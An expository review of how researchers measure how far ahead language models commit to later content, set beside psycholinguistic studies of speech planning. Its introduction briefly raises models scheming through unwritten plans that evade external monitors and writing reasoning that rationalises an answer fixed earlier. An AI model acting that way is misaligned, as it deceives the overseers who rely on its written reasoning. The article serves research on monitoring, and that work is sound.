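# Measuring How Far Ahead Language Models Commit to Upcoming Content

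## How people and language models produce text piece by piece

Language models write, and people speak, one small piece at a time. In both cases, some later content may be fixed before it appears. A language model's planning horizon is the distance between the point where a piece of content becomes fixed and the point where it appears in the text. Researchers can count that distance in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), words or steps. The distance is hard to measure because "fixed" can mean several things and most of the evidence is inside the model.

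Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, the words "A rhyming couplet" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". "Rabbit" may have become the ending only after "starving", when the line needed a rhyme and "rabbit" was the best one available. Or it may have become the ending before "His", in which case the other six words were leading up to it. We can't tell which from the couplet alone, because it would read the same in both cases.

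How far ahead a model commits matters to people who oversee models, because much monitoring consists of reading what a model writes. If a model settles on an answer or an action long before any sign of it appears, the text in between may be a poor guide to how it made the choice. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting an external monitor. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a less dramatic case in which models under pressure towards a wrong answer often write out reasoning that justifies it, so the answer must have been influencing the model before the reasoning began.

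### How a transformer writes a line

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for", where their example model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, which is called sampling. The program adds the token to the text, the model computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the process repeats without ever requiring a whole line at once.

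Sampling involves chance, so one prompt can lead to many different second lines. For the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues removed the chance by always taking the most probable token, so the model writes "rabbit" whenever it gets this prompt. The prompt therefore determines the ending, but this doesn't show that the model planned it, just as the first domino in a row can determine the fall of the last without any plan. It is more useful to ask whether anything inside the model represents "rabbit" early on, and whether the rest of the line depends on it.

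Most large language models are transformers, networks that process each token through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, put the number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. The token enters at the bottom as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector gathers information on its way up. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A hidden state is the vector at one token position and one layer. The main model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers. After the top layer, a final step turns the hidden state at the latest position into probabilities for the next token.

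Each layer has two main parts. The feed-forward part, also known as the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on every position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and in the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin give, its output at position i is a weighted sum:

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, over all j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, and the weight αᵢⱼ sets how much position i draws on it. The model computes this weight by comparing the vectors at the two positions, and a closer match gives a larger weight. The condition j ≤ i is important for questions about planning because it means a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

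When the model processes the line break after "grab it", the second line does not exist yet, so any information about "rabbit" in the hidden state there came from the prompt alone. Six words later, at "starving", the model can retrieve that information through attention. However, attention in a given layer reads the output of the layer below at earlier positions, so if the model works out a rhyme at layer 20 at the line break, later positions can access it only from layer 21 upwards.

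A person who is stuck for a rhyme can stop and think. A transformer can't pause silently in this way because it spends a fixed amount of processing on each token, as *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) points out. It runs the same stack of layers to produce "a" as to produce "rabbit", so the harder word gets no extra processing, and the easier one may leave capacity to spare. The last word of the couplet has to rhyme with "grab it", suit someone hungry for a carrot and fit the grammar of the line so far. If one pass through the layers is too short for all of that, the model has to do some of the work at earlier positions.

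### Why next-token training can reward preparation

Training seems at first to give a model no reason to prepare in this way. At each position, training computes a loss, which is large when the model gave the real next token a low probability, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The loss at the line break depends only on how well the model predicted the first word of the next line, not on whether it has a rhyme ready.

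But training minimises the sum of the losses over the whole text, and the computation at one position feeds into later ones through attention. Write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, and θᵢ for the parameters as the model uses them at position i. The training signal for the computation at position i is then

Σ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ, over all j ≥ i

where ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ, the gradient, measures how the loss at j responds to a small change in those parameters. The term with j = i rewards a good prediction of the very next token. Wu and colleagues trace any pressure to prepare to the terms with j > i, which reward leaving something useful behind for later. Training will therefore push the computation at the line break to help with a word seven places on, provided that this lowers the total.

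Wu and colleagues set out two possibilities for how much this pressure matters in practice. In pre-caching, the model computes something of no use for the next token because it will help with later tokens. In what they call breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the next token also happens to help later, so the model prepares for the future only by accident. To distinguish the two, they trained "myopic" models, deleting the terms with j > i from their training signal. If a myopic model performs as well as an ordinary one, pre-caching does not improve the ordinary model's performance.

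The first experiment used an artificial task that nearly requires preparation. The model receives a string of random numbers, and at unpredictable positions it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten. A two-layer transformer can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each position and add them up when the sum is needed. When 30% of positions required the sum, the ordinary model's error was 0.003. The myopic model's error was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 that a model would get by always answering zero. These results show that transformers can learn to pre-cache when the task requires it.

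The results for ordinary English were very different. Using the architecture of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, Wu and colleagues measured a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version with no access to earlier positions scored 5.33. Earlier context therefore reduced the loss by 2.05 points with normal training, and myopic training lost only 0.12 points of that improvement, or about 6%. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation, although pre-caching became more important as model size increased in tests on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

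I would not lean hard on the 6%.

The models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the figure is an average over all tokens, most of which need no preparation. Rhymes at the ends of lines are so rare that preparing for them would barely change the average.

At the couplet's line break, the next word is "His", and it is hard to see how "rabbit" would help predict it. A representation of "rabbit" at that position would therefore look like pre-caching. The same representation at "starving" would not be evidence of planning, because "rabbit" is the next word.

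### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's hidden states. They might collect the hidden states at the line breaks of several thousand couplets and train a probe to predict the word that ends the next line. A good score suggests that the hidden states contain this information, but *Undercurrent* (2026) notes the known pitfall that a probe can learn to do the task itself. For instance, if the hidden states contain only the sound of "grab it", a capable enough probe might learn that "rabbit" is a likely rhyme.

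Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the method. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as the carrot line and a line that calls for another rhyme. In a third run, the researcher swaps in a hidden state from one of the earlier runs and checks whether the output changes. Probing and patching can disagree, so a careful study needs both. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three model families they probed, but patching showed that only one model relied on it.

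Steering needs only one prompt. The researcher adds a vector that represents some content, such as the word "green", to a hidden state and checks whether the output moves towards that content.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which complicates all of these methods. A transcoder is an auxiliary model designed to get around this problem. It imitates a feed-forward part of the network with a much larger set of units, called features, almost all of which are zero on any given input. Ideally each feature responds to one concept, so a researcher can label one "rabbit", then switch it off or turn it up and see what the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen did both, turning features up to five times their usual strength. The imitation is imperfect, so Lindsey and colleagues treat what they find in their 30-million-feature transcoder as a hypothesis and test it by intervening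 on the original model.

### How people build a sentence

Psychologists have studied the same question in human speakers for about half a century. According to *Grammatical Encoding for Speech Production* (Wheeldon and Konopka, 2023), all cognitive models of speaking owe a great deal to a blueprint that Willem Levelt published in 1989. In this blueprint, speaking starts with a message, the content the speaker wants to convey, which has no word order yet. For someone about to say the carrot line, the message would contain a man, a carrot, the seeing and the grabbing.

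The next stage is grammatical encoding. The speaker first retrieves words as lemmas, entries that hold a word's grammatical properties but not its sound, and builds a structure that puts them in order, with "he" as the subject and "carrot" as the object of "saw". After that, the speaker works out the sound form and then moves the mouth to say it.

Rough arithmetic shows that a speaker cannot take each word through all these stages before starting on the next. *Syntactic flexibility and planning scope* gives an average rate of 4.23 syllables per second for Dutch conversation, and about 600 milliseconds for preparing a single word up to its first syllable. The carrot line has nine words and ten syllables, so it takes about 2.4 seconds to say at the Dutch rate. Preparing the nine words one after another would take 5.4 seconds. Short words like "a" may well need less time, but the difference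 is large. A speaker therefore has to do some of the preparation before speaking and some while speaking.

Researchers broadly agree that people produce language incrementally, starting to speak when only part of the utterance is ready and planning the rest as they go. They disagree about planning scope, which is how much of the utterance people prepare before they begin. At one extreme, linear incrementality holds that a speaker can start from a single concept, find the word "he", begin to say it, and move on to "saw" and then "carrot", with the structure of the sentence emerging along the way. At the other extreme, hierarchical incrementality holds that the speaker first works out who did what to whom, then uses this framework to retrieve the words in the order that the syntax requires.

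Few findings require choosing between the extremes. Wheeldon and Konopka report recent suggestions that speakers may have no default and plan one way or the other depending on conditions. *Planning to be incremental* describes a similar middle position, in which people plan some of what they will say before they speak when circumstances allow.

Scope can also differ between levels of planning. Konopka (2025), in *Scope of Message Planning*, notes the common assumption that speakers can plan their message further ahead than their words, so a speaker may have the whole event in mind but only the first phrase ready to say. Similarly, a model at the line break might represent the sound of the rhyme but no particular word, or represent both "rabbit" and "habit" without yet favoring either.

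The evidence for speakers and models differs, however. Speech researchers cannot inspect a speaker's internal states directly, so they rely heavily on delays before speech and on eye movements. A transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers, so it does not hesitate over a hard word, but researchers can inspect its hidden states. The counterpart of the word-by-word extreme is improvisation, in which the model picks a word only on reaching its position, with no earlier representation steering towards it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) began with roughly this hypothesis about the carrot couplet, but found candidate rhymes already active at the line break.

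## What counts as being committed to later content

Claude 3.5 Haiku's candidate rhymes at the line break in the carrot couplet included both "rabbit" and "habit". If commitment only requires a word to be present somewhere in the hidden state, the model had already committed to both. A stricter standard might put its commitment to "rabbit" several words later. Researchers must therefore choose a standard before they can say how far ahead a model plans, and published horizons differ partly because researchers have chosen different standards.

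The same probes on the same hidden states can give different horizons depending on the baseline they are compared with. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models write 2,000 stories. They used probes on the hidden states at the end of each event to predict whether later events would change a character's mind, the relations between characters or the world of the story. In all four models, the probes did better than a guess based on how common each kind of event is for at least four events ahead. They did better than predictors based on the text so far for only one event ahead.

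How early probes can detect a model's answer also depends on the task. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed hidden states while models wrote out their reasoning. When the task was to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times, the probes' accuracy in predicting the final answer stayed near chance (50%) until the model had counted the last digit. On easier questions, the earliest hidden states already gave a rough signal of the answer.

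### Readable, preferred, settled and used

"The model has planned this word" can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence. The weakest is that a probe can read the word from the hidden state. Some work requires only this. For example, *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) studies models generating series of numbers and treats it as a sign of forward planning if the model's internal vector at one point predicts later numbers.

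A hidden state can hold content that the model never writes. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed hidden states into short codes and measured how much the codes for one stretch of text reveal about those for another. They found that models keep information about correct continuations other than the one they produce, so a word that can be read from a hidden state, such as "rabbit", may be one of several candidates.

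The second claim is that the model prefers the word. A model prefers "rabbit" at a given point in the line if most continuations sampled from that point would end in "rabbit". This is a fact about the model's output probabilities, so a researcher can establish it without a probe.

Preferences can change as the line goes on, so the third claim is that the preference has settled. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define commitment on yes-or-no questions as the first position where the model favours its eventual answer with at least 88% confidence and after which it never favours the other answer. The lead is the number of tokens from that position until the answer becomes visible. Because a later reversal would cancel the commitment, they can identify the commitment point only once the response is complete.

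With sampling, restarting the model from earlier and earlier positions can show when it begins to give its final answer. Without sampling, as with the carrot couplet, every restart gives the same text, so the test always places the commitment at the first token. Zhang and colleagues call such a test tautological.

The fourth claim is that the model uses the representation, both to produce the word and to shape what comes before it. Neither a settled preference nor a good probe is enough to establish this. Zhang and colleagues could nudge the model's preference by steering hidden states, but its final answers did not reliably change. Jung and colleagues could shift the kinds of events in one model's stories by steering along a direction taken from a probe, but the same method failed in another model whose upcoming events a probe could predict about as well.

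### How the published definitions differ

Most definitions of latent planning concern this fourth claim. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the model has a representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept more than one token later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write a context in which the word fits.

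*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar idea into a procedure for testing individual features. A feature passes the first test, future-token encoding, if a later token is among those it promotes most strongly. It passes the second, precursor influence, if suppressing it changes the next token and at least one other token before the later one, and also removes the later token from the output.

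| Definition | What the earlier state must contain | Required effect on the later content | Required effect on the words in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation of the planned word or concept | Causes it | Causes a context that licenses it |
| *What’s the plan?*, "successful" planning | Properties of the goal words | Causes them | Makes the goal words more likely |
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature that promotes the exact token | Suppression removes it | Suppression changes them |
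| Ma and Rui, planning-compatible representation | The rhyme, much easier to read here than at other positions | None | None |
| Ma and Rui, causally active planning site | No separate requirement | Replacing the state redirects the output to another rhyme | None |

Papers can use the term "forward planning" to mean different things. *What's the plan?* defines it as creating a representation that encodes properties of later words, and requires causation only for successful planning. Hanna and Ameisen require causation for forward planning itself. A good probe result could therefore support forward planning under the first definition without showing whether it occurs under the second. The causal definition is safer to adopt because it excludes content that the model stores but doesn't use.

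The definitions also differ in what they require of the words in between. Nainani and colleagues require only that those words change when the researcher suppresses the feature, and the words don't have to lead up to the later content. *What's the plan?* tests directly whether they do. It takes a finished second line, removes its final word and the whole first line, and has the model fill in the ending again. The remaining words count as leading up to the rhyme if the model still tends to produce it.

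The suppression test has a further difficulty. Suppose that suppressing "rabbit" makes the second line of the carrot couplet open with "The" instead of "His". The model is now writing a different line, and "rabbit" may disappear for that reason alone. The definition lists the changed opening and the missing rhyme separately, but they are then a single piece of evidence.

Where an intervention works matters too. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, splits the original claim about the carrot couplet into three parts:

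- The intervention works at only one position.
- That position is the line break, well before the rhyme.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the line begins.

The first part alone is compatible with improvisation. If the intervention works only at the position just before the rhyme, it may be directly influencing the choice of the next word.

### Hard cases

Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read "6" from the hidden state at "2", and the model's preference for "6" two numbers later is strong and never changes, so the first three claims all hold. But the model only needs to add two to the last number, which doesn't require representing "6" at "2".

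Even an intervention could mislead here. If a researcher replaces the hidden state at "2" with one from a series of odd numbers, the model may write "5" next, and the numbers after that will follow from the "5" in the text. To rule this out, the researcher can keep the swapped hidden state but restore the original numbers in the text. If the later number still changes, the swap affected it through the hidden states.

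"The capital of Texas is Austin" is harder. A model may well have a representation of "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. Hanna and Ameisen would accept this as forward planning. They would not accept it as latent planning unless the representation also caused the word "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was. Under the other definitions:

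- Ma and Rui's causal test, carried over from rhymes to capitals, would count "Texas" as a planning site, since it requires nothing of the words in between.
- Nainani and colleagues would not call it planning, because "is" stays the same. It doesn't fit their description of improvisation either, in which a feature has an effect only just before its word appears.
- For Wu and colleagues, "Austin" would be a clear case of pre-caching precisely because it is of no use in predicting "is".

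Requiring backward planning excludes some cases of commitment. A model could settle on an answer at once, write three neutral sentences that would suit any answer, and then give the one it had settled on. This would not count as latent planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, although the answer was fixed throughout. Commitment and latent planning therefore need separate names, and evidence against one is not evidence against the other.

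Hanna and Ameisen also tested a case that others had treated as planning. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in Llama-3 8B. They then replaced the hidden states at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In all the models tested, the new animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and the original usually remained. This counts against forward planning at that position, though the model could still use information from earlier tokens in the prompt, which the researchers had not changed. The generated text also gives little sign of backward planning. For example, one model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

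Sometimes the target is already in the prompt. In one of Nainani and colleagues' coding examples, features promoted the word "for" several tokens early, and suppressing them had all the required effects. But "for" also occurred earlier in the prompt, so the features might have reflected that occurrence rather than a plan. The researchers label such cases "can't say" and exclude them from their counts. This is prudent, but the same rule would exclude every multiple-choice question. Comparing two answers that are both in the prompt, as Zhang and colleagues do with "yes" and "no", avoids the problem because presence alone does not favour either answer.

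Papers disagree about how to treat prompts that contain a strong cue to the target. In a couplet, for example, the last word of the first line determines the rhyme. *What's the plan?* found that steering at this word changes the rhyme of the second line, and took this as evidence that the model represents the planned rhyme there. Ma and Rui saw the same kind of effect but concluded that most models just use the word throughout the second line. However, Ma and Rui's definition, taken literally, would count the word as a planning site.

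Their more cautious reading seems right if we consider only this intervention. Changing the hidden state at the rhyme word is much like changing the word itself, so a model that improvised, looking back for a rhyme only at the end, would respond the same way. The case for planning in *What's the plan?* must therefore depend on its other test, which examines whether the words in between led up to the new rhyme.

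### Choosing the grain and the unit

A horizon also depends on the grain, which is how finely the researcher describes the content. In a couplet, the content could be the exact word, the rhyme sound or the topic. For a question, it could be the answer in any wording. For a model operating a computer, it could be an action such as deleting a file, whichever command the model uses.

A coarser grain can only move the commitment point earlier, if the threshold stays the same. Let p(w) be the share of sampled continuations that end in the word w. The share that end in a given rhyme sound R is

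p(R) = Σ p(w), over all words w with that sound

The share of continuations that end in a given sound can't be smaller than the share that end in any one word with that sound. If 50% of continuations end in "rabbit" and 40% in "habit", 90% have the sound. With a threshold of 80%, the model has a strong preference for the sound but not for any one word.

Coarse content is also easier to guess, so it needs a higher baseline. In Jung and colleagues' stories, 58% of events changed the world of the story, so a probe's accuracy should be compared with the 58% it would get by always predicting a change. A test that is too fine-grained can miss commitment. Nainani and colleagues look for features that promote an exact token, and they classed one couplet by a small model as improvisation even though the model was using features for speech sounds. A test for the rhyme sound might have classed it differently.

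Tokens are the natural unit for a language model, but the same number of tokens can hold different amounts of content. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, a span of 172 tokens covers 58 numbers, because commas and spaces take up tokens too. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Ma and Rui found the rhyme word two tokens before the end of the prompt in Gemma and one token before it in Qwen and Llama, because the models handle the comma differently.

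Some researchers measure distance as a share of the text instead. *What's the plan?* reports the earliest point at which steering changes the model's preferred next word, as a percentage of the second line counted from its end. This makes short and long lines comparable, but it can mislead when lengths vary a lot. Xu and colleagues compared a model that reasoned for about 1,000 characters with others that took 10,000 or more, so the last tenth of the reasoning is about 100 characters for the first model and at least 1,000 for the others.

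Steps and events are closer to what a reader cares about, but they vary in length and someone has to decide where each begins. In Jung and colleagues' stories, the average gap between events was 220 characters for one model and 661 for another. A horizon measured in steps is easier to interpret if the paper also gives the typical number of tokens per step.

### One couplet with three different numbers

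The following couplet and its measurements are invented. A model receives the line "She left her umbrella on the train" and writes "and walked the whole way home in rain". Each word is one token, and the later content is the exact word "rain".

A researcher measures the decodable horizon by comparing a probe with a predictor that sees only the text. To find the causal horizon, the researcher takes a second run, in which the model followed the first line "She twisted her ankle on the train" with "and walked the whole way home in pain". The researcher copies one hidden state at a time from this run into the original and lets the model finish the line. When the copied states come from control runs that also ended in "rain", up to 5% of lines end in "pain". To find the commitment point, the researcher samples many continuations from each position and requires at least 80% to end in "rain" at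 that position and every later one.

| Last token read | Tokens until "rain" | Probability of "rain": probe / text only | Lines ending in "pain" after the swap | Continuations ending in "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train | 9 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 2% | 40% |
| line break | 8 | 0.38 / 0.24 | 3% | 41% |
| and | 7 | 0.39 / 0.25 | 3% | 43% |
| walked | 6 | 0.52 / 0.36 | 4% | 82% |
| the | 5 | 0.53 / 0.37 | 31% | 81% |
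| whole | 4 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 36% | 39% |
| way | 3 | 0.71 / 0.52 | 42% | 84% |
| home | 2 | 0.78 / 0.60 | 47% | 88% |
| in | 1 | 0.90 / 0.71 | 68% | 95% |

The probe first beats the text-only predictor at the line break, so the decodable horizon is 8 tokens. The earliest swap that clearly changes the ending is at "the", so the causal horizon is 5 tokens. The commitment point is at "way", 3 tokens before the end. At "walked", the model gave "rain" a much higher probability than other endings, but after "whole" it gave "length of the lane" a higher probability, so the earlier preference doesn't count. Since "rain" is also the first visible sign of the choice, the lead is 3 tokens.

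The three numbers need not come in this order. A model might hold the same information at two positions. Replacing it at only one of them would then have little effect, and the causal horizon would look short even if the preference had settled early. *What's the plan?* found something like this in Gemma 3 27B, which could still plan its rhymes if it could attend to either the rhyme word or the line break, but not if it could attend to neither.

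None of the three numbers is enough to show whether the model engaged in latent planning. If the model still wrote "whole way home in" after each successful swap and changed only the last word, the hidden states would have influenced the ending but not the words before it. Those words fit "pain" as well as "rain", so Hanna and Ameisen's second condition would not be met.

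## How speech researchers measure planning ahead

In many experiments, psychologists make a later word or stretch of a sentence harder or easier to prepare, then measure how long people take to start talking. If the start time changes, people must have been working on that later part before they spoke. Psychologists use timing because they can't swap a speaker's internal states between runs, as researchers do with a model.

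A start time that stays the same suggests that people didn't wait until the later part was ready, but they may still have been preparing it in the background. Start times therefore show the minimum that speakers need to prepare before they begin, which may be less than they have prepared by then.

### Timing the first word

In 1999, Smith and Wheeldon asked people to describe rows of three moving drawings, naming the drawings from left to right. For some displays, people were supposed to say "The dog and the foot move above the kite", and for others, "The dog moves above the foot and the kite". Both sentences are single clauses with the same three nouns, and they differ mainly in whether the longer phrase comes first or last.

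Someone who plans word by word should start both sentences equally fast, because both begin with "the dog". Someone who plans the whole clause should too, because the two clauses are equally complex. Only someone who plans the opening phrase should take longer to start the sentence that opens with "the dog and the foot". Wheeldon and Konopka report that speakers took 77 milliseconds longer to start such sentences, which suggests they planned the first phrase before speaking.

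When Martin and colleagues (2010) had people just list the objects, the delay disappeared, which suggests that the display didn't cause it. The display was a possible cause because the two drawings in the longer phrase also move together and form a larger visual group.

A speaker needs about 600 milliseconds to prepare a single word, so a 77-millisecond delay is too short for people to have finished preparing "the dog" and only then started on "the foot". Either they prepared the two nouns largely in parallel, or they prepared the second only in part. We can't tell from the delay alone whether the extra time went into the idea of a foot, the grammar of the phrase or the word itself.

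Allum and Wheeldon (2007) investigated which phrase speakers prepare before they start a sentence. English speakers began "The cup above the hat is blue" about 100 milliseconds sooner than "The cup and the hat are blue", although both subjects contain the same two nouns. In Japanese, the counterpart of "above the hat" comes before "the cup". Each noun added to this opening phrase delayed Japanese speakers by about 50 milliseconds, even though the subject's total length stayed the same. Speakers seem to prepare whichever phrase their grammar puts first, even when it isn't what the sentence is about.

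Sentences that open with a conjoined phrase take longer to start in writing as well as in speech. *Advance planning in written and spoken sentence production* (Roeser, Torrance and Baguley, 2019) reports this result from three experiments, each with 32 people who described pictures both aloud and in writing. Speakers have a reason to prepare more than their language system strictly requires, because a pause mid-sentence can mislead a listener. Readers never see where a writer paused, so the delay in writing shows that the effect doesn't depend on having a listener.

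They also made the second noun easier or harder to retrieve. In one experiment they varied its codability, which depends on how many names people use for the object, and in the other two they primed its name. The results did not support the idea that people must retrieve the second noun before they start speaking. People may prepare a unit as large as a phrase without retrieving all of its words.

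### Interfering with a single word

Comparing two different sentences always leaves some doubt about which difference caused the delay. To avoid this, Meyer (1996), in *Lexical Access in Phrase and Sentence Production*, kept the utterance the same and interfered with one word at a time. Dutch students saw two objects side by side and said, for example, "the arrow and the bag" or "the arrow is next to the bag". Around the time the objects appeared, the students heard a word that was irrelevant to the task.

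Such a word slows the speaker down if it is similar in meaning to the object's name, because the two words compete. For example, "monkey" makes "camel" harder to find. A word that sounds similar to the name speeds the speaker up by activating some of the sounds they need, as the Dutch word *slab* (bib) does for *slak* (snail). Meyer could therefore test separately whether people had chosen a word and whether they had retrieved its sound.

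| Relation of the spoken word | Utterance | Effect on start time when related to the first noun | Effect when related to the second noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | Phrase | 23 ms slower | 23 ms slower |
| Similar meaning | Sentence | 38 ms slower | 26 ms slower |
| Similar sound | Phrase | 43 ms faster | 7 ms slower, not significant |

So before speaking, people had chosen both nouns but retrieved the sound of only the first. Meyer found the same limit on sound with full sentences. In the experiment on sound in phrases, each pair of objects appeared in both orders, and each object was matched with the same spoken words in either position, to check that the objects themselves weren't responsible.

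Zhao and Yang (2016), in *Lexical Planning in Sentence Production Is Highly Incremental*, reached a different conclusion about the second noun. They used semantic blocking, an effect in which people name pictures more slowly when all the pictures in a block come from one category, such as zoo animals, than when the categories are mixed. Many researchers attribute the slowdown to difficulty choosing the word. Two groups of 24 Chinese speakers described pairs of pictures while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Some sentences joined the two nouns with "and", as in "The chair and the boat are both red", and others put "above" between them.

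When the first nouns in a block shared a category, people started speaking later, and their brain responses differed between 250 and 350 milliseconds after the pictures appeared. When the second nouns shared a category, neither measure changed, and a second session with other objects gave the same result. Zhao and Yang conclude that people choose only the first noun before they speak. Their procedure repeated the same few pictures and used one sentence type per block, which should have made it easier to plan further ahead. Still, the conclusion depends on finding no effect, and Meyer's effects for second nouns were only 20 to 30 milliseconds.

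The choice of technique can't explain the whole disagreement, because Zhao and Yang had previously used a version of picture-word interference and found interference only for the first noun. They suggest that display time explains the difference. Meyer's pictures disappeared after 800 milliseconds, often before the person had started speaking, which gave people a reason to find both names quickly. Zhao and Yang left theirs on the screen for 4,000 milliseconds. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the display time.

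Zhao and Yang's speakers still took longer to start the sentences with "and", although they showed no sign of having chosen the second noun. This weakens the case that Smith and Wheeldon's delay was time spent finding words. An experiment by Zhao, Alario and Yang (2015) also makes it less likely that the delay comes from building the sentence's structure. They showed people both pictures before a colour cue indicated which kind of sentence to say, and the delay disappeared. People could build the structure only after the cue, so a delay due to structure should have remained. The start times in both studies would make sense if people identify the second object before they speak but find its name later.

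### Following the speaker's eyes

People usually look at an object while preparing to name it, so researchers can use an eye tracker to follow that preparation through the whole sentence. Griffin (2001) had people describe three objects in the form "The A and the B are above the C" and varied the objects' codability, which is lower when an object has several plausible names. A schooner, for example, might be called a "ship", a "boat" or a "sailboat". The codability of the first object affected when people started speaking, but the codability of the other two did not.

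Wheeldon and Konopka report that in this and similar studies, people looked at the objects one by one in the order they named them. How long they looked at each object depended on how hard its own name was, not the next one's. Their eyes moved on shortly before they said the name, which suggests they planned about one word ahead. But people used the same sentence frame on every trial, so they had little structure to plan. When the sentences vary more, people usually scan the whole picture first.

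When people describe pictures of events, they look earlier at the things they will mention later. In *Incrementality in Planning of Speech During Speaking and Reading Aloud*, Ganushchak and Chen (2016) had Dutch speakers describe scenes with sentences such as "The frog catches the fly". On average, speakers first looked at the frog after about 340 milliseconds and at the fly after about 830. They began to speak after nearly 1,900 milliseconds, about a second after first looking at the fly. They began 62 milliseconds sooner if they had just heard a story that mentioned a fly, so something about the last word of the sentence must have mattered before they started speaking.

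A second group read the same sentences aloud. They started speaking after about 830 milliseconds, and the story made no significant difference to that time. They didn't look at "fly" until after they had started speaking. Ganushchak and Chen report a delay of about 1,000 milliseconds, although their averages imply 400 to 500. With either figure, two people can say the same sentence after very different amounts of preparation. A reader doesn't have to work out what happened in a picture or choose the words, and you can't tell from the finished sentence whether the speaker read it or described a picture.

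A recent study of children shows another way that similar start times can hide different preparation. In *The development of children's advance planning scope in sentence production*, Slikkerveer, Daum and Sauppe asked 41 five-year-olds, 29 seven-year-olds and 42 adults to describe pictures of animals. Every group took longer to start "The cat and the dog move above the mouse" than "The cat moves above the dog and the mouse". The adults looked at the cat and then the dog before speaking, but the children divided their attention between the two throughout, the five-year-olds more than the seven-year-olds.

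Slikkerveer and colleagues treat looks at the second animal as a sign that speakers are retrieving its name, but this inference may be too strong. People can look at a dog to see what it is or where it is going without yet retrieving the word "dog". Roeser and colleagues also found no need for speakers to retrieve the second noun before they start speaking.

### When words and sounds change places

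Some of the earliest evidence about planning came from slips of the tongue, which Garrett analysed in the 1970s and 1980s. Meyer gives the examples "give the baby to the banana", where the speaker exchanged two words, and "get my care hut", where the speaker exchanged the first consonants of "hair" and "cut".

A speaker can put "baby" where "banana" belongs only if both words are available at the same time. The distance between the two parts of an exchange therefore roughly measures how far ahead the speaker had planned. Words that swap places usually belong to the same grammatical class and often come from different phrases in the same clause. Sounds that swap places nearly always come from the same phrase, often from neighbouring words, and those words need not belong to the same class. This suggests that speakers plan words over roughly a clause, and sounds over only one or two words.

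The difference in grammatical class helps show where in the process each error occurs. Nouns tend to exchange with nouns, so word exchanges probably happen while the speaker is assigning words to grammatical roles. Sound exchanges depend on how close the words are, not on their class, so they probably happen later, once the words are in order.

However, speech errors are exceptions, and a word exchange shows only that the speaker had a later word available on that occasion. The exchange may have happened because that word was ready unusually early. Exchanges are therefore better evidence that speakers can plan as far as a clause ahead than that they usually do.

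### Words in order or structure first

Linear incrementality proposes that speakers retrieve words in the order they say them, which would let them start quickly and keep little in memory. It predicts no second-noun effects, consistent with the results reported by Griffin and by Zhao and Yang. It also offers an account of sentence structure, in which the first word a speaker finds goes first and the rest of the sentence has to fit around it. Gleitman and colleagues (2007) drew speakers' attention to one character in a scene. The speakers looked at that character within 200 milliseconds and tended to mention it first.

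Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Linear incrementality in focus and accentuation processing during sentence production*, extended this view to emphasis. They had people describe scenes in the form "A is above B, not C", with contrastive stress on either the first or the second noun. People started speaking sooner when the stress fell on the first noun. Emphasis began to affect their eye movements at about 460 milliseconds for the first noun and about 920 for the second. Zhang and Zhang conclude that speakers plan emphasis in the order of mention.

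Speech errors suggest that speakers may plan stress for a whole phrase rather than one word at a time. When speakers exchange two words by mistake, the pattern of stress tends to stay where it was. If they planned stress word by word, it should move with the words. They may instead set up the pattern first and then pay attention to the stressed words in order, which would produce much the same eye movements as word-by-word planning.

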